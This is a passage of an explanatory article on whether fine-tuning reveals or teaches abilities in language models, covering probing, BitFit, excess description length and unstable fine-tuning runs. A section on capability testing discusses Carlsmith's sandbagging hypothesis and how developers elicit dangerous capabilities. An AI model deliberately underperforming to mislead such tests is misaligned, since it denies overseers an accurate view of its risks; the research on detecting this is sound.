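Since a linear probe is in effect a new head, these results support the view that a little training can reveal what prompting misses. But judging an answer is a different task from producing one. When the researchers used the probe to choose among the 1,000 samples, accuracy rose only from 21.2% to 23.7%. It would have reached 32.0% if the samples had always included the correct answer. The inequality guarantees that ideal fine-tuning could make the model judge answers at least as well as the probe does, but not that it could make the model generate the correct ones.

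### Inoculation by fine-tuning

Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, used failure after extra training as evidence of a defect in the model. They studied challenge datasets, which are test sets that other researchers had designed to make models fail. A model may fail on one because its training data lacked such examples or because it can't handle them. To find out which, they fine-tuned the model on a small amount of the challenge data, then tested it again on both the challenge and the original task.

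If the model then did well on both tests, they blamed the original training data. If neither score changed, they concluded that the challenge had revealed a "fundamental weakness of the model". If the original score fell, the two datasets probably conflicted.

Five of their challenges use the same task as MultiNLI, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The sixth is an altered version of SQuAD, a reading comprehension test.

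| Challenge | What it contains | Challenge score after extra training | Original score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | "and true is true" after the second sentence | recovers almost fully | stays high |
| Negation | "and false is not true" after the second sentence | recovers almost fully | stays high |
| Spelling errors | a misspelled word | barely changes | stays high |
| Length mismatch | "and true is true" five times after the first sentence | barely changes | stays high |
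| Numerical reasoning | sentences that compare quantities | recovers fully | falls substantially |
| Adversarial SQuAD | a misleading sentence at the end of the passage | recovers by about 60% | falls |

One of the models, ESIM, needed only 100 examples to recover more than 90% of the accuracy it had lost on word overlap and negation, which is strong evidence that the original failure was superficial. ESIM also needed only 100 examples for numerical reasoning, but Liu and colleagues doubted that it had learned any arithmetic, because three simple rules could solve over 80% of that dataset. For example, 35% of the dataset's second sentences contained "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those had the same correct answer.

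The two failures are weaker evidence. ESIM had lost only 2.5 points on length mismatch, so it had little to recover. Spelling errors are stronger evidence, because a version of ESIM that also took individual letters as input did no better. But fine-tuning on a small number of misspelled sentences can show only that the model doesn't adapt quickly. Liu and colleagues note that the amount of challenge data might affect their conclusions.

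Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019), in *Diversify Your Datasets*, replied that success after inoculation can be misleading too. They trained BERT-base on MultiNLI and tested it on new sentences about quantities, such as whether a marriage that lasted more than 7 years lasted more than 2. It chose the right answer out of three 40% of the time. After 10,000 training examples it seemed to have learned the task, and with 100,000 it was nearly perfect. By the standard of Liu and colleagues, the original failure was due to the training data and not to a weakness in BERT.

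But when Rozen and colleagues trained BERT on numbers from 30 to 49 and tested it on 60 to 79 or 200 to 299, its accuracy stayed below 70% even after 20,000 examples. They suspected that it had mostly memorized pairs of numbers, and concluded that it had an inherent weakness after all.

That conclusion goes too far. The training set had only twenty different numbers, so BERT could do well by memorizing, and the experiment doesn't show what it would have learned from a wider range. The experiment does show why the upper bound applies only to one distribution of examples. The best weights for numbers from 30 to 49 may fail on 200 to 299 even if other weights would handle both.

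The kind of variety needed in the training data also depended on the task. Rozen and colleagues trained BERT to recognize that "I baked him a cake" means the same as "I baked a cake for him". It did well on verbs that had not appeared in this training, but worse on complicated sentences if it had trained only on simple ones.

### Defining capability by fine-tuning

Some researchers define "capable" partly in terms of fine-tuning. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* counts a model as capable of a task if one can get it to do the task by prompting it, editing it, or fine-tuning it on far less data than pretraining used. The technique must draw on abilities "latent in the model rather than adding new capabilities".

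Under this definition, successful light fine-tuning is enough to show that a model has a capability, but only if we already know that the training elicited the ability and didn't teach it. The small amount of data is supposed to show this, but pretraining uses so much text that a dataset could be a tiny fraction of it and still be large enough to teach a new skill. The paper also argues that Codex could tell when users wanted correct code because one could easily fine-tune it to detect the instruction, but this was an assumption that nobody tested.

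The upper-bound argument depends on the converse, that a capable model will succeed after fine-tuning. Carlsmith (2023) proposes something close to this in *The "no sandbagging on checkable tasks" hypothesis*. Sandbagging means performing below one's ability, often on purpose. Under the hypothesis, if a model can do a task and people can check whether it has done it, existing training methods can get the model to do it, with rare exceptions. Carlsmith's example is a computer that nobody knows how to hack, which displays a blue banana if someone succeeds. If a model can hack the computer, training should be able to get it to do so.

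If the hypothesis is true, a model's failure after serious training on a checkable task is good evidence that it can't do the task. Carlsmith thinks the hypothesis is plausible but is unsure. It is supported by the fact that the model already has the knowledge, so training only has to bring it out. But training may have nothing to reward if the model never makes a successful attempt, which counts against the hypothesis.

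If "capable" means only that fine-tuning would bring out the ability, the hypothesis is true by definition. One suggestion from the discussion of Carlsmith's post avoids this by using two different amounts of training. A model counts as capable if about 1,000 good demonstrations would be enough to bring out the ability, even if nobody has them. Experiments could refute this version of the hypothesis, which predicts that developers can get the same behavior with a much larger effort, such as 1% of the pretraining budget.

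### Do probes predict fine-tuned scores?

If fine-tuning mostly brings out what a model already encodes, models with better probe scores should also do better after fine-tuning. Zhu, Shahtalebi and Rudzicz tested this on 25 models in *Predicting Fine-Tuning Performance with Probing* (2022). Five were original models, including RoBERTa and XLNet. The other 20 were copies of four of these that the researchers had damaged by training them on scrambled Wikipedia text.

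They probed all 12 layers of each model for seven properties, such as tense and the depth of the syntax tree, which gave 84 probe scores per model. They then used some of these scores to predict the model's accuracy after fine-tuning on each of six language tasks. With the best three scores for each task, the prediction error was 42% to 81% smaller than with random numbers in place of probe scores.

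Those figures are too optimistic. There are 95,284 ways to choose three scores out of 84, and the researchers picked the best combination for each task but did no such search with the random numbers. With only 25 models, some combinations will fit well by chance. A fairer test uses the scores from all 12 layers for a single property, with no search. In that test the error still fell by about 40% on average, but the results varied widely. Scores for whether the subject is singular or plural cut the error by 79% for the task of judging whether sentences are acceptable, but increased it by 20% for judging whether one sentence follows from another.

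The damaged copies also make prediction easier, since damage can lower both kinds of score even if they aren't otherwise closely related. Zhu and colleagues therefore show that probing and fine-tuning measure some of the same things, but not that a probe score could replace a fine-tuned one. Probing did take much less computing time, with 0.7 hours on a graphics processor and 1.3 hours on an ordinary processor, while fine-tuning on the six tasks took about 30 hours on a graphics processor.

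### Capability tests in 2026

AI developers face the same problem when they test whether a model could help someone build a weapon or carry out a cyberattack. A low score is reassuring only if nobody could later get the model to perform much better. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines elicitation as a procedure that puts an upper bound on how well a model might perform once in use. The paper lists fine-tuning as one technique, along with prompting and scaffolding (software that gives the model tools and manages its work).

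Developers seldom fine-tune a model on the dangerous task itself. OpenAI's safety framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), calls for the best available scaffolding and a version of the model that almost never refuses. It mentions fine-tuning for cases where OpenAI will release the weights, because outsiders could then fine-tune the model themselves. It also describes any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model may later do.

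In *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* (2025), a former OpenAI employee argued that only OpenAI had committed to testing versions trained for a specific dangerous task, and that there was little evidence it was doing so. The more common method is to test a "helpful-only" version, which developers have not trained to refuse harmful requests. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a survey of company practices, mentions helpful-only versions along with tools and extended thinking time.

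This was still the approach in 2026. Anthropic tested whether a helpful-only version of Claude Opus 5 could run an online influence campaign and found it well below the level needed to do so on its own. It later ran a similar test with a helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1. Using a helpful-only version removes refusal as a reason for a low score, but the model has had no special training on influence campaigns, so the test is weaker than the upper-bound argument calls for.

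For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI instead used probes to identify refusals and counted each one as a success, to get "a conservative upper bound on performance", according to the system card quoted in *GPT-6 Astra: The System Card, Alignment and What Comes Next*. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, refuses 25 and gets 15 wrong. Its adjusted score is 85, the score it would get if it answered every refused question correctly. Training on the task could still raise the score above 85 by correcting some of the 15 wrong answers.

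Other evaluators look for an upper bound without training the model. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) recommends giving AI agents a small number of long, realistic tasks and letting people step in when a refusal, a CAPTCHA or a technical fault blocks them. This would be impractical for hundreds of tasks.

The choice of elicitation method can matter more than the choice of model. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, cites work by the evaluation organization METR in which changing the elicitation method affected results on some agent tasks much more than changing the model version did. The audit argues that a capability claim without its elicitation method describes only one test configuration.

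## Does successful fine-tuning show that the ability was already there?

A model that does a task well after fine-tuning may have had the ability since pretraining, or it may have learned it from the fine-tuning examples. Fine-tuning usually changes BERT and similar models very little. This is the most common argument that the ability was already there, but a small change could still add a new ability.

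### What fine-tuning changes in BERT

In *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020) compared the original BERT-base with versions they fine-tuned on MultiNLI, dependency parsing and SQuAD, in which the model marks the words in a passage that answer a question.

To measure how much each layer had changed, they took 5,000 tokens and calculated the similarity between every pair of token vectors, once in the original network and once in the fine-tuned one. They then correlated the two sets of similarities. A correlation of 1 means the layer arranges the tokens in the same way relative to one another as before. On Wikipedia sentences, the MultiNLI network had a correlation of 0.84 with the original in the second-to-last layer. The SQuAD network resembled the original up to layer 7, while the parsing network began to diverge at layer 4 or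 5.

Most layers also didn't need to change. When the researchers froze the lower part of BERT during fine-tuning, accuracy on MultiNLI held up until they froze the last two layers as well. SQuAD scores fell once three or fewer layers were free to change.

They also ran the edge-probing suite before and after fine-tuning. The first row of the table gives the probe's F1 score on the original BERT, and the other rows give the change from that score for two baselines and the three fine-tuned networks.

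| Network | Part of speech | Constituents | Dependencies | Semantic roles | Relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original BERT | 97.5 | 84.4 | 95.5 | 92.9 | 79.5 |
| Words alone | −9.0 | −12.9 | −15.6 | −13.6 | −20.7 |
| Random BERT | −13.6 | −24.1 | −18.2 | −15.0 | −40.5 |
| After MultiNLI | −0.2 | −2.2 | −0.5 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| After SQuAD | −1.5 | +0.1 | −2.5 | −2.9 | −0.4 |
| After parsing | −0.2 | +4.4 | +0.2 | −0.5 | −2.5 |

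Fine-tuning on MultiNLI and SQuAD added almost nothing that these probes could detect, and it removed little. The small loss is less surprising given that the probes received a blend of all the layers, so they could still read the information from lower layers that fine-tuning had barely changed.

Fine-tuning changes the top layers most, but that isn't strong evidence that it elicits an existing ability. Merchant and colleagues point out that the training signal is strongest near the output and weakens in lower layers, so the top layers may change most whatever the network had already learned.

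Parsing needed the largest change, even though probes had found syntax easily accessible in BERT. If a shallow change were a sign of prior knowledge, parsing should have needed the smallest. Merchant and colleagues suggest that working out a whole tree takes additional layers, but they leave the question open. The depth of the change evidently depends on what the network has to do with the information, as well as on whether the information was already there.

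### Moving information to the right token

Fine-tuning can also raise a probe's score by moving information instead of adding it. In *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge*, Mosbach, Khokhlova and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT (a variant of BERT that reuses the same weights in every layer). Their tasks included judging whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable (CoLA) and whether a film review is positive or negative (SST-2). They then trained linear probes to detect whether two neighboring words had been swapped. Some probes received the vector of the first token, which the fine-tuned head also uses, and others received the average of all the token vectors.

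These are the changes in probe accuracy, in percentage points, averaged over layers 7 to 12:

| Model | CoLA, first token | CoLA, average | SST-2, first token | SST-2, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | +4.73 | +1.45 | −4.63 | −3.24 |
| RoBERTa | +5.35 | +1.74 | −7.22 | −4.87 |
| ALBERT | +3.39 | +0.66 | −5.15 | −2.73 |

Most of what training on CoLA appeared to teach the models about word order was information that the pretrained model had already computed at other tokens. Fine-tuning improved the probe's score on the first token, but most of the gain disappeared when the probe used averaged token vectors. The first-token score after fine-tuning seldom exceeded what a probe could get from the averaged vectors of the original model. In RoBERTa, fine-tuning also spread the first token's attention over more of the sentence in the last three layers. These results are the best evidence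 for eliciting in these BERT studies because they show where the information was before fine-tuning.

After fine-tuning on SST-2, word order became less accessible, and the models also got worse at predicting hidden words. Mosbach and colleagues conclude that sentiment training changes the representations more drastically than CoLA does. Sentiment training also ran longer. With 32 examples per update, one pass through the 67,000 SST-2 reviews takes about 2,100 updates, while three passes through the 8,600 CoLA sentences take about 800. Mehrafarin and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Data Size in Probing Fine-tuned Models*, later found that probe results after fine-tuning depend on the size of the fine-tuning dataset, so comparisons between tasks should use datasets of the same size.

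### Training one number in a thousand

A different argument for eliciting starts from how few weights training needs to adjust. *BitFit* (2021) is the main source for it. The paper compares several ways of fine-tuning BERT-base on a standard set of language tasks, with these average scores:

| What training may change | Average score |
|---|---|
| The head only | 62.1 |
| The head and a random selection of weights, as many as there are bias terms | 78.5 |
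| The head and the bias terms | 82.4 |
| All weights | 82.3 |

The bias terms make up about 0.1% of the network. Logan, Balazevic and colleagues, in *Cutting Down on Prompts and Parameters*, report that training them also matches or beats standard fine-tuning with only a few examples. *BitFit* takes its results as support for the view that fine-tuning mainly exposes what the network learned in pretraining. nostalgebraist suggested that training the biases might work because it only changes how much weight the model gives to patterns it could already recognize.

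The formula for a single hidden unit shows what nostalgebraist had in mind:

output = max(0, w·h + b)

The weights w determine which pattern in h the unit responds to. Raising or lowering b changes how strong the pattern has to be before the unit responds, but it doesn't change the pattern.

The biases inside attention are even more limited. Attention gives a token a weighted average of the other tokens' "value" vectors vᵢ, with weights aᵢ that add up to one. If training adds a bias b to every value vector, the result is

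Σ aᵢ(vᵢ + b) = Σ aᵢvᵢ + b

So the same vector b is added to every token, whatever the text. Any processing that depends on the text must come from weights that training did not change. In *BEFT*, Huang, Balashankar and Aminifar found that with little data, training these value biases generally works better than training the biases of the query and key vectors, which determine the attention weights aᵢ.

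But nostalgebraist's explanation doesn't easily account for the row with random weights in the *BitFit* table. Full fine-tuning improves on training the head alone by 20.2 points, and training an equally small random selection of weights gains 16.4 points, or 81% of that improvement. Those weights are mostly entries in the matrices, so changing them alters which patterns the units respond to. A small change is therefore enough for most of the improvement, even when it does more than adjust thresholds.

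The small number of trained weights doesn't by itself show that there was no room to learn the task. A bias stored as a 32-bit number can hold at most 32 bits, so BERT's 100,000 or so biases could in theory hold 3.2 million bits, while the 392,702 three-way labels in MultiNLI contain at most about 622,000. In practice, a network can't use anything like its full storage capacity. On SQuAD, full fine-tuning did overtake bias-only training as the amount of data grew, as one would expect if the biases can store only a limited amount of information.

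### What biases can do in a random network

*BitFit* cites earlier work in which image-recognition networks with random weights reached reasonable accuracy after researchers trained only their normalization layers, which rescale and shift the activations. Those networks had no prior knowledge to elicit. *Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases* (2024) shows more generally that if a network with fixed random weights is wide enough, training only its biases can make it approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs as closely as desired.

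The exclusive-or problem from earlier shows how this is possible. Its solution uses two hidden units, one computing max(0, a + b) with an outgoing weight of 1 and the other computing max(0, a + b − 1) with an outgoing weight of −2.

Now take a layer of 1,000 hidden units, each with two incoming weights and one outgoing weight, all drawn at random from −2, −1, 1 and 2. A given unit has the three weights needed for the first role with probability 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/64, and the same goes for the second role. The chance that the layer lacks a suitable unit for either role is less than one in a million. Training then only has to find the right biases:

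- 0 for one unit with the first set of weights
- −1 for one unit with the second set
- −4 for all the others, which switches them off, because their weighted inputs never exceed 4

The network now computes the exclusive-or, although its weights were never trained and it had no earlier exposure to the problem. The biases acted as switches that selected two useful units out of a thousand.

The example also shows why the network has to be wide. With ten random units instead of 1,000, the chance of having both necessary units is about 2%. A complicated function needs many units with more specific weights, so the required width grows quickly. The theorem shows that suitable biases exist, but not that training will find them from a few hundred examples.

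Random transformers can learn some tasks too. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) trained only the embeddings, which convert tokens to vectors and back, and got random transformers to solve problems such as modular arithmetic. Tasks like this suit a random network because a short rule covers every case. Answering questions about the world requires many facts, and a random network has none, so they would all have to come from the fine-tuning data.

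These results show that a small update doesn't prove the ability was already there, though they don't show that BERT learned its tasks from bias-only training. The natural control is to train the same biases on the same examples in a BERT with random weights. If that network scored far below 82.4, pretraining must have contributed something that the labels and the architecture could not.

### Success with a different ability

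Fine-tuning may also succeed by adapting an ability related to the one the researcher has in mind. In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) set up an experiment that let them distinguish this from cases where the model already had the ability in question.

They pretrained a small transformer on strings of letters from an artificial grammar. Its tasks included counting how often a given letter occurred. In one version, 99.9% of the counting problems were to count *a*s and 0.1% were to count *b*s. They then fine-tuned the transformer to count *b*s, using data in which a chosen share of the strings contained exactly one more *b* than *a*.

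That pattern creates a shortcut. In "abbab" there are two *a*s and three *b*s, so a network that counts the *a*s and adds one gets the right answer. In "aabb" the same method gives three, which is wrong.

The network that had rarely been trained to count *b*s usually learned the shortcut. It did well on test strings that followed the pattern and badly on the rest, unless the learning rate was high and some fine-tuning strings broke the pattern. Linear probes could still recover the number of *a*s from its activations. At a low learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored its ability to count *a*s and reduced its accuracy on *b*s. Jain and colleagues call such a small, removable addition a "wrapper".

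They saw the same thing in a network that they hadn't trained, whose weights they had compiled from a hand-written program for counting *a*s. After they fine-tuned it on *b*s at a low learning rate, its attention was still on the *a*s.

This is good evidence that fine-tuning can leave an old ability in place and build on it. It also makes it harder to infer from successful fine-tuning that the ability was already there. Someone who tested only strings with one more *b* than *a* would conclude that pretraining had taught the network to count *b*s, when it had mostly taught it to count *a*s.

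Jain and colleagues write that fine-tuning rarely alters the underlying capabilities, but in one case in their experiments it taught the network a new one. When *b* had been common enough in pretraining, the fine-tuned network counted *b*s correctly with or without the pattern. Its accuracy had been low at the start, so they conclude that it learned to count *b*s during fine-tuning.

They also trained networks to go back to counting *a*s. Those with plenty of earlier practice on *b*s recovered within 100 to 1,000 steps, and those with little practice took about 3,000. A comparison network, pretrained on *b*s and trained to count *a*s for the first time, took 4,500 steps. The gap between 3,000 and 4,500 is too small to distinguish reviving an ability from learning it, at least without repeating the experiment many times.

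### Comparing with a model that never had the ability

The clearest way to find out what pretraining contributed is to pretrain a model without examples of the ability and then fine-tune it in the same way. Jain and colleagues did this with small language models that write children's stories to order. They pretrained some models on stories that included plot twists, fine-tuned them to stop writing twists, and then fine-tuned them to start again. They pretrained a control model on stories without twists. The table shows the share of stories with a twist during the last stage of fine-tuning, for the control and for one of the six versions of the experiment.

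| Model | Before | After 30 steps | After 300 steps | After 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twists in pretraining, then trained away | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| No twists in pretraining | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The two models look alike in the first and last columns but differ in how fast they learned.

Nearly all of the published percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, so each probably comes from only 16 stories. If so, the comparison after 30 steps is between nine stories and five, a difference that could easily be chance. But all six versions were ahead of the control at that point, scoring between 44% and 88%. Their loss on stories with twists also fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level the control never reached.

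Researchers can seldom repeat the pretraining of a large model with one ability left out. Training the same architecture from random weights takes less compute, but it is a less specific control because it removes everything the model gained from pretraining. That includes word meanings and well-scaled activations, which help with almost any language task. If pretrained BERT learns a task faster than randomly initialized BERT, pretraining gave it something useful, but not necessarily the ability in question.

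Two other controls need no additional pretraining. A researcher can plot accuracy against the number of fine-tuning examples, or remove the language from the task. Talmor and colleagues (2019) used both in *oLMpics*, a set of symbolic reasoning tasks, to find out how much of a model's performance came from pretraining and how much from fine-tuning.

Suppose researchers fine-tune a model to say whether a 41-year-old is older than a 38-year-old. If it gets this right after 50 examples, it probably learned what "older" means during pretraining, whereas a model that needs 5,000 may have learned the comparison from the labels. To test this inference, the researchers can replace every word except the two numbers with a meaningless filler and repeat the fine-tuning. If the model learns just as fast from "41" and "38" alone, its success doesn't show that pretraining had taught it what the question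 means.

According to Mosbach and colleagues, *oLMpics* found that RoBERTa generally outperformed BERT and that the performance of both depended heavily on context. Similarly, Rozen and colleagues' BERT learned to compare numbers from 30 to 49 but often failed on other ranges. An ability that comes from pretraining should usually extend to cases that the fine-tuning data left out, so it is worth testing those cases too.

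### Excess description length

Learning curves are hard to compare by eye. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) reduces each curve to a number of bits. It first counts the bits needed to send the labels with the online code that Voita and Titov used for probes, but it fine-tunes the whole language model on the labels instead of training a probe.

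Part of this cost pays for things the model learns, and part is uncertainty that remains however long it trains. To separate them, Donoway and colleagues subtract what the same number of new labels would cost with the finished model:

EDL = Σ loss(i) − n · L_test

The sum runs over the n training examples, loss(i) is the model's loss on the i-th label before it trains on that label, and L_test is the finished model's average loss per label on new examples. The result, called the excess description length (EDL), measures how much information the model learned from the labels that also helps with new examples.

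Memorized labels don't add to the EDL. If labels are chosen at random from four options, each takes 2 bits to encode in training. Each also takes 2 bits in the test, where memorization doesn't help, so the EDL is zero. The surplus description length of Whitney and colleagues is similar but subtracts the best achievable loss, which researchers often don't know.

### A worked example

One of the paper's toy models describes a task made up of many separate things to learn. For example, suppose a model has to translate 100 French words and can't yet translate any of them. Each word has 1,024 equally likely translations, so encoding the translation of a word the model hasn't seen takes log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. Each training example shows one word at random, and after seeing a word once the model always translates it correctly, so encoding its translation then takes 0 bits.

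After n examples, the share of words the model has not yet seen is about e^(−n/100). Encoding the training labels has taken about 1,000 × (1 − e^(−n/100)) bits, and encoding the labels of n new examples would take about 10n × e^(−n/100) bits. The EDL is the first number minus the second.

For comparison, suppose a second model has already learned the 100 words in eight languages, but not which language the researcher wants. If the eight translations of the first word all differ, the first label takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits to encode and identifies the language. Later labels add no bits, so the EDL stays at 3 bits.

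| Training examples | Cost of training labels | Cost of as many new labels | EDL | EDL per example | EDL per example, second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95 | 90 | 5 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| 50 | 393 | 303 | 90 | 1.80 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 632 | 368 | 264 | 2.64 | 0.03 |
| 180 | 835 | 298 | 537 | 2.98 | 0.02 |
| 500 | 993 | 34 | 960 | 1.92 | 0.006 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.5 | 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.003 |

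After ten examples, the first model has learned nearly ten words, but few of them would come up in the next ten examples, so the EDL is only 5 bits. As the model learns more of the vocabulary, new examples more often contain words it knows, and the EDL per example rises. It peaks at about 180 examples and then falls, because most further examples repeat words the model already knows. The total EDL levels off at 1,000 bits, which is 100 words at 10 bits each.

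Both models end up translating perfectly, but the first needed 1,000 bits from the labels and the second only 3. Donoway and colleagues propose using this difference to test whether fine-tuning elicited an ability or taught it. In their account, the EDL per example falls from the start when fine-tuning elicits an ability, and rises before it falls when fine-tuning teaches one. The total EDL, relative to how much the model improves, is also small for eliciting and large for teaching.

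They explain fast eliciting by saying that a single label can give a model many bits about which rule to follow, even if the label has only two possible values. This is true only of surprising labels. If just one of eight equally likely rules predicts "yes", a "yes" singles out that rule and supplies 3 bits, but the model gave that "yes" a probability of only 1/8. A two-valued label can supply at most one bit on average.

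### Does the measure separate eliciting from teaching?

The paper is theoretical, but it summarizes experiments on arithmetic and reasoning tasks with Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and a small model trained on children's stories, ranging from 1 to 14 billion parameters. The two patterns appeared across these models and tasks, and randomly reassigning the labels brought the EDL close to zero.

The most convincing experiment changed what a model knew but kept the task the same. Donoway and colleagues taught a model to multiply using ordinary operator notation, then fine-tuned it on a task that needs multiplication. The results switched from the pattern for teaching an ability to the pattern for eliciting one, and the amounts of information involved fell by a factor of 10 to 100. Because the researchers had added the ability themselves, they knew what result the measure should give.

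Donoway and colleagues also varied how many parameters training could change. In teaching, restricted fine-tuning fell behind full fine-tuning once it had to absorb more than about 1 bit per trained parameter. At that rate, 100,000 parameters, about as many as BERT has biases, could absorb 100,000 bits, or a hundred vocabularies like the one in the example. In eliciting, restricted fine-tuning fell behind much sooner, at 0.01 to 0.1 bits per parameter, and they don't yet have a theory that explains the gap.

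In practice the shape of the curve can be ambiguous. Models often have to learn an answer format as well as the task, which changes the early part of the curve, so the paper recommends scoring only the answer itself. The peak can also be missed if the smallest dataset is too large. In the vocabulary example, the curve peaks when the number of examples is about 1.8 times the number of things to learn. At that ratio, the curve for a task with only three things to learn peaks at about five examples, and a researcher whose smallest dataset has 50 will see only the decline. Eliciting and teaching then differ in degree, according to how much the model still has to learn from the labels.

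A low total can also mean that the task is simple. A rule such as "answer yes if the sentence has an even number of words" takes few bits to specify, even for a model that has never used it. Measuring the EDL of a control model without the ability would help here, as it did with the plot twists. If the control needs about as few bits, the total is low because the task is simple rather than because of what the pretrained model knew.

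EDL also would not have revealed the shortcut in the counting experiment. It uses test examples of the same kind as the training examples, and if every string has one more *b* than *a*, counting the *a*s and adding one gives the right answer on the test too. The network would need only a few bits to learn to add one, so the result would look like eliciting. Only strings that break the pattern, such as "aabb", would show that the network had been counting the wrong letter.

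## Can fine-tuning fail although the model has what the task needs?

The upper-bound argument assumes that training finds the best available weights, or comes close. In several known cases, training doesn't do this. In most of them, the same kind of network did far better after a change to the random seed, the data, the input format or the training signal.

### Runs that differ only in their random seed

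Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, fine-tuned BERT-large 2,100 times on four language tasks. Within each task, every run had the same pretrained weights, data and settings, and runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the random starting weights of the new head, which make up 0.0006% of the network.

On the three smaller tasks, some runs did only about as well as always giving the most common answer. One of these tasks is RTE, where the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another. It has about 2,500 training examples, and the most common answer is right 53% of the time. The best of 625 runs got 77.3%, about seven points more than earlier papers had reported for the same model, BERT, but runs with the worst seeds were more likely to end up near 53% than to beat it. A researcher who happened to use one of those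 seeds might have concluded that BERT lacks what the task needs.

The 77.3% is somewhat inflated because Dodge and colleagues picked the best run using the same 277 examples they used to score it. With so few examples, chance alone can shift a score by two or three points. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) fine-tuned BERT-base and BERT-large 1,000 times each to recognize paraphrases, and estimated how much of the variation between runs was real. The BERT-base runs that scored in the top 15% on one set of examples were only 0.09 points above average on another, so their lead was almost entirely luck. For BERT-large, the differences were mostly real, with an estimated standard deviation of 2.08 points, compared with 0.21 for BERT-base.

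*On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow, 2020) investigates why some fine-tuning runs fail. On RTE, successful runs brought the training loss close to zero. In failed runs it stayed near 0.69, the loss from giving both answers a probability of one half, so the model hadn't learned even its training examples. In these runs, the gradients, which the training algorithm uses to update each weight, had almost vanished in the lower layers, so most of the network barely changed.

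Many researchers had blamed failed fine-tuning runs on small datasets, but Mosbach and colleagues found that the number of updates mattered more than the number of examples. They cut three larger datasets down to 1,000 examples each. Many more runs failed with the usual three passes through the data, but only one of 75 failed when they trained for as many updates as on the full dataset.

The usual recipe also left out a part of the training algorithm called bias correction, which makes early updates smaller. At update t, it multiplies the step size by

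√(1 − 0.999ᵗ) / (1 − 0.9ᵗ)

This factor is 0.32 at the first update, 0.15 at the tenth and 0.31 at the hundredth. Three passes through the RTE data take only about 470 updates, so without the correction the steps are much larger for much of training.

Mosbach and colleagues put the correction back and trained for 20 passes instead of three. Over 25 seeds, average accuracy on RTE rose from 50.9%, which is worse than always giving the most common answer, to 67.3%. That is about as high as the best run with the old recipe, which scored 67.5%. Both recipes started from the same pretrained weights, so the old average was not an upper bound on what those weights encoded.

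### An easier rule that fits the training data

A run can also learn its training data well but fail because it learned the wrong rule. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT-base 100 times on MultiNLI, again varying only the head's starting weights and the order of the examples. On new MultiNLI examples, all 100 runs scored between 83.6% and 84.8%.

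The runs were then tested on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that the second sentence follows from the first whenever all its words appear there. This usually works on MultiNLI, where "follows" is the answer for 90% of the training pairs with such an overlap. It fails on pairs like "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor". The runs scored from 0% to 66% on such pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

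The better runs didn't get these scores by rejecting every pair, since every run scored at least 72% on each type of HANS example for which the shortcut gives the right answer. Some runs had therefore learned to use at least some information about who did what to whom, starting from the same pretrained weights as the runs that scored zero. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work that found the two kinds of run in separate valleys of the loss surface. More training would probably not have moved a run from one valley to the other.

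Probes can recover semantic roles from BERT with over 90% accuracy, so it is puzzling that so many fine-tuned models did not use them. In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) proposed that the rule a model learns depends on how easy the right feature is to extract compared with the shortcut, and on how many training examples contradict the shortcut.

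They first tested this on small networks, without pretraining, that classified sequences of ten numbers. In the original training data, the number 2 appeared in every sequence with a positive label and in no others, so checking for a 2 was a perfect shortcut. The researchers then replaced some of the data with counterexamples, which contained a 2 but had a negative label. When the right rule was "the sequence contains a 1", which is as easy to detect as a 2, the networks learned it even when only 0.1% of the data were counterexamples. When the right rule was "the first number equals the last", they kept using the shortcut even when counterexamples made up a large part of the data. Measured by description length, this second rule took about 398,000 bits to learn, compared with about 400 for the shortcut.

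The researchers then fine-tuned pretrained models to judge whether sentences were grammatical, using 20 combinations of a grammatical rule and a shortcut. In one combination, the rule was that the verb must agree with its subject, and the shortcut was that the noun just before the verb was singular in every acceptable training sentence. "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman" is acceptable, but the same sentence with *wounds* is not. A model that checks only for a singular noun before the verb accepts both.

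The models did better when the right feature was easier to extract relative to the shortcut. The rank correlation over the 20 combinations was 0.79 for BERT, 0.83 for RoBERTa, 0.73 for GPT-2 and 0.57 for T5, another pretrained model. Lovering and colleagues conclude that an easy feature can hide a harder one, so fine-tuning may fail to reveal a feature that a probe can decode. They note that they haven't shown the relationship to be causal. Their measure of extractability comes from training the whole network to detect a feature, so it is closer to fine-tuning than to ordinary probing. This similarity makes the correlation less surprising, but it doesn't weaken the point about hidden features.

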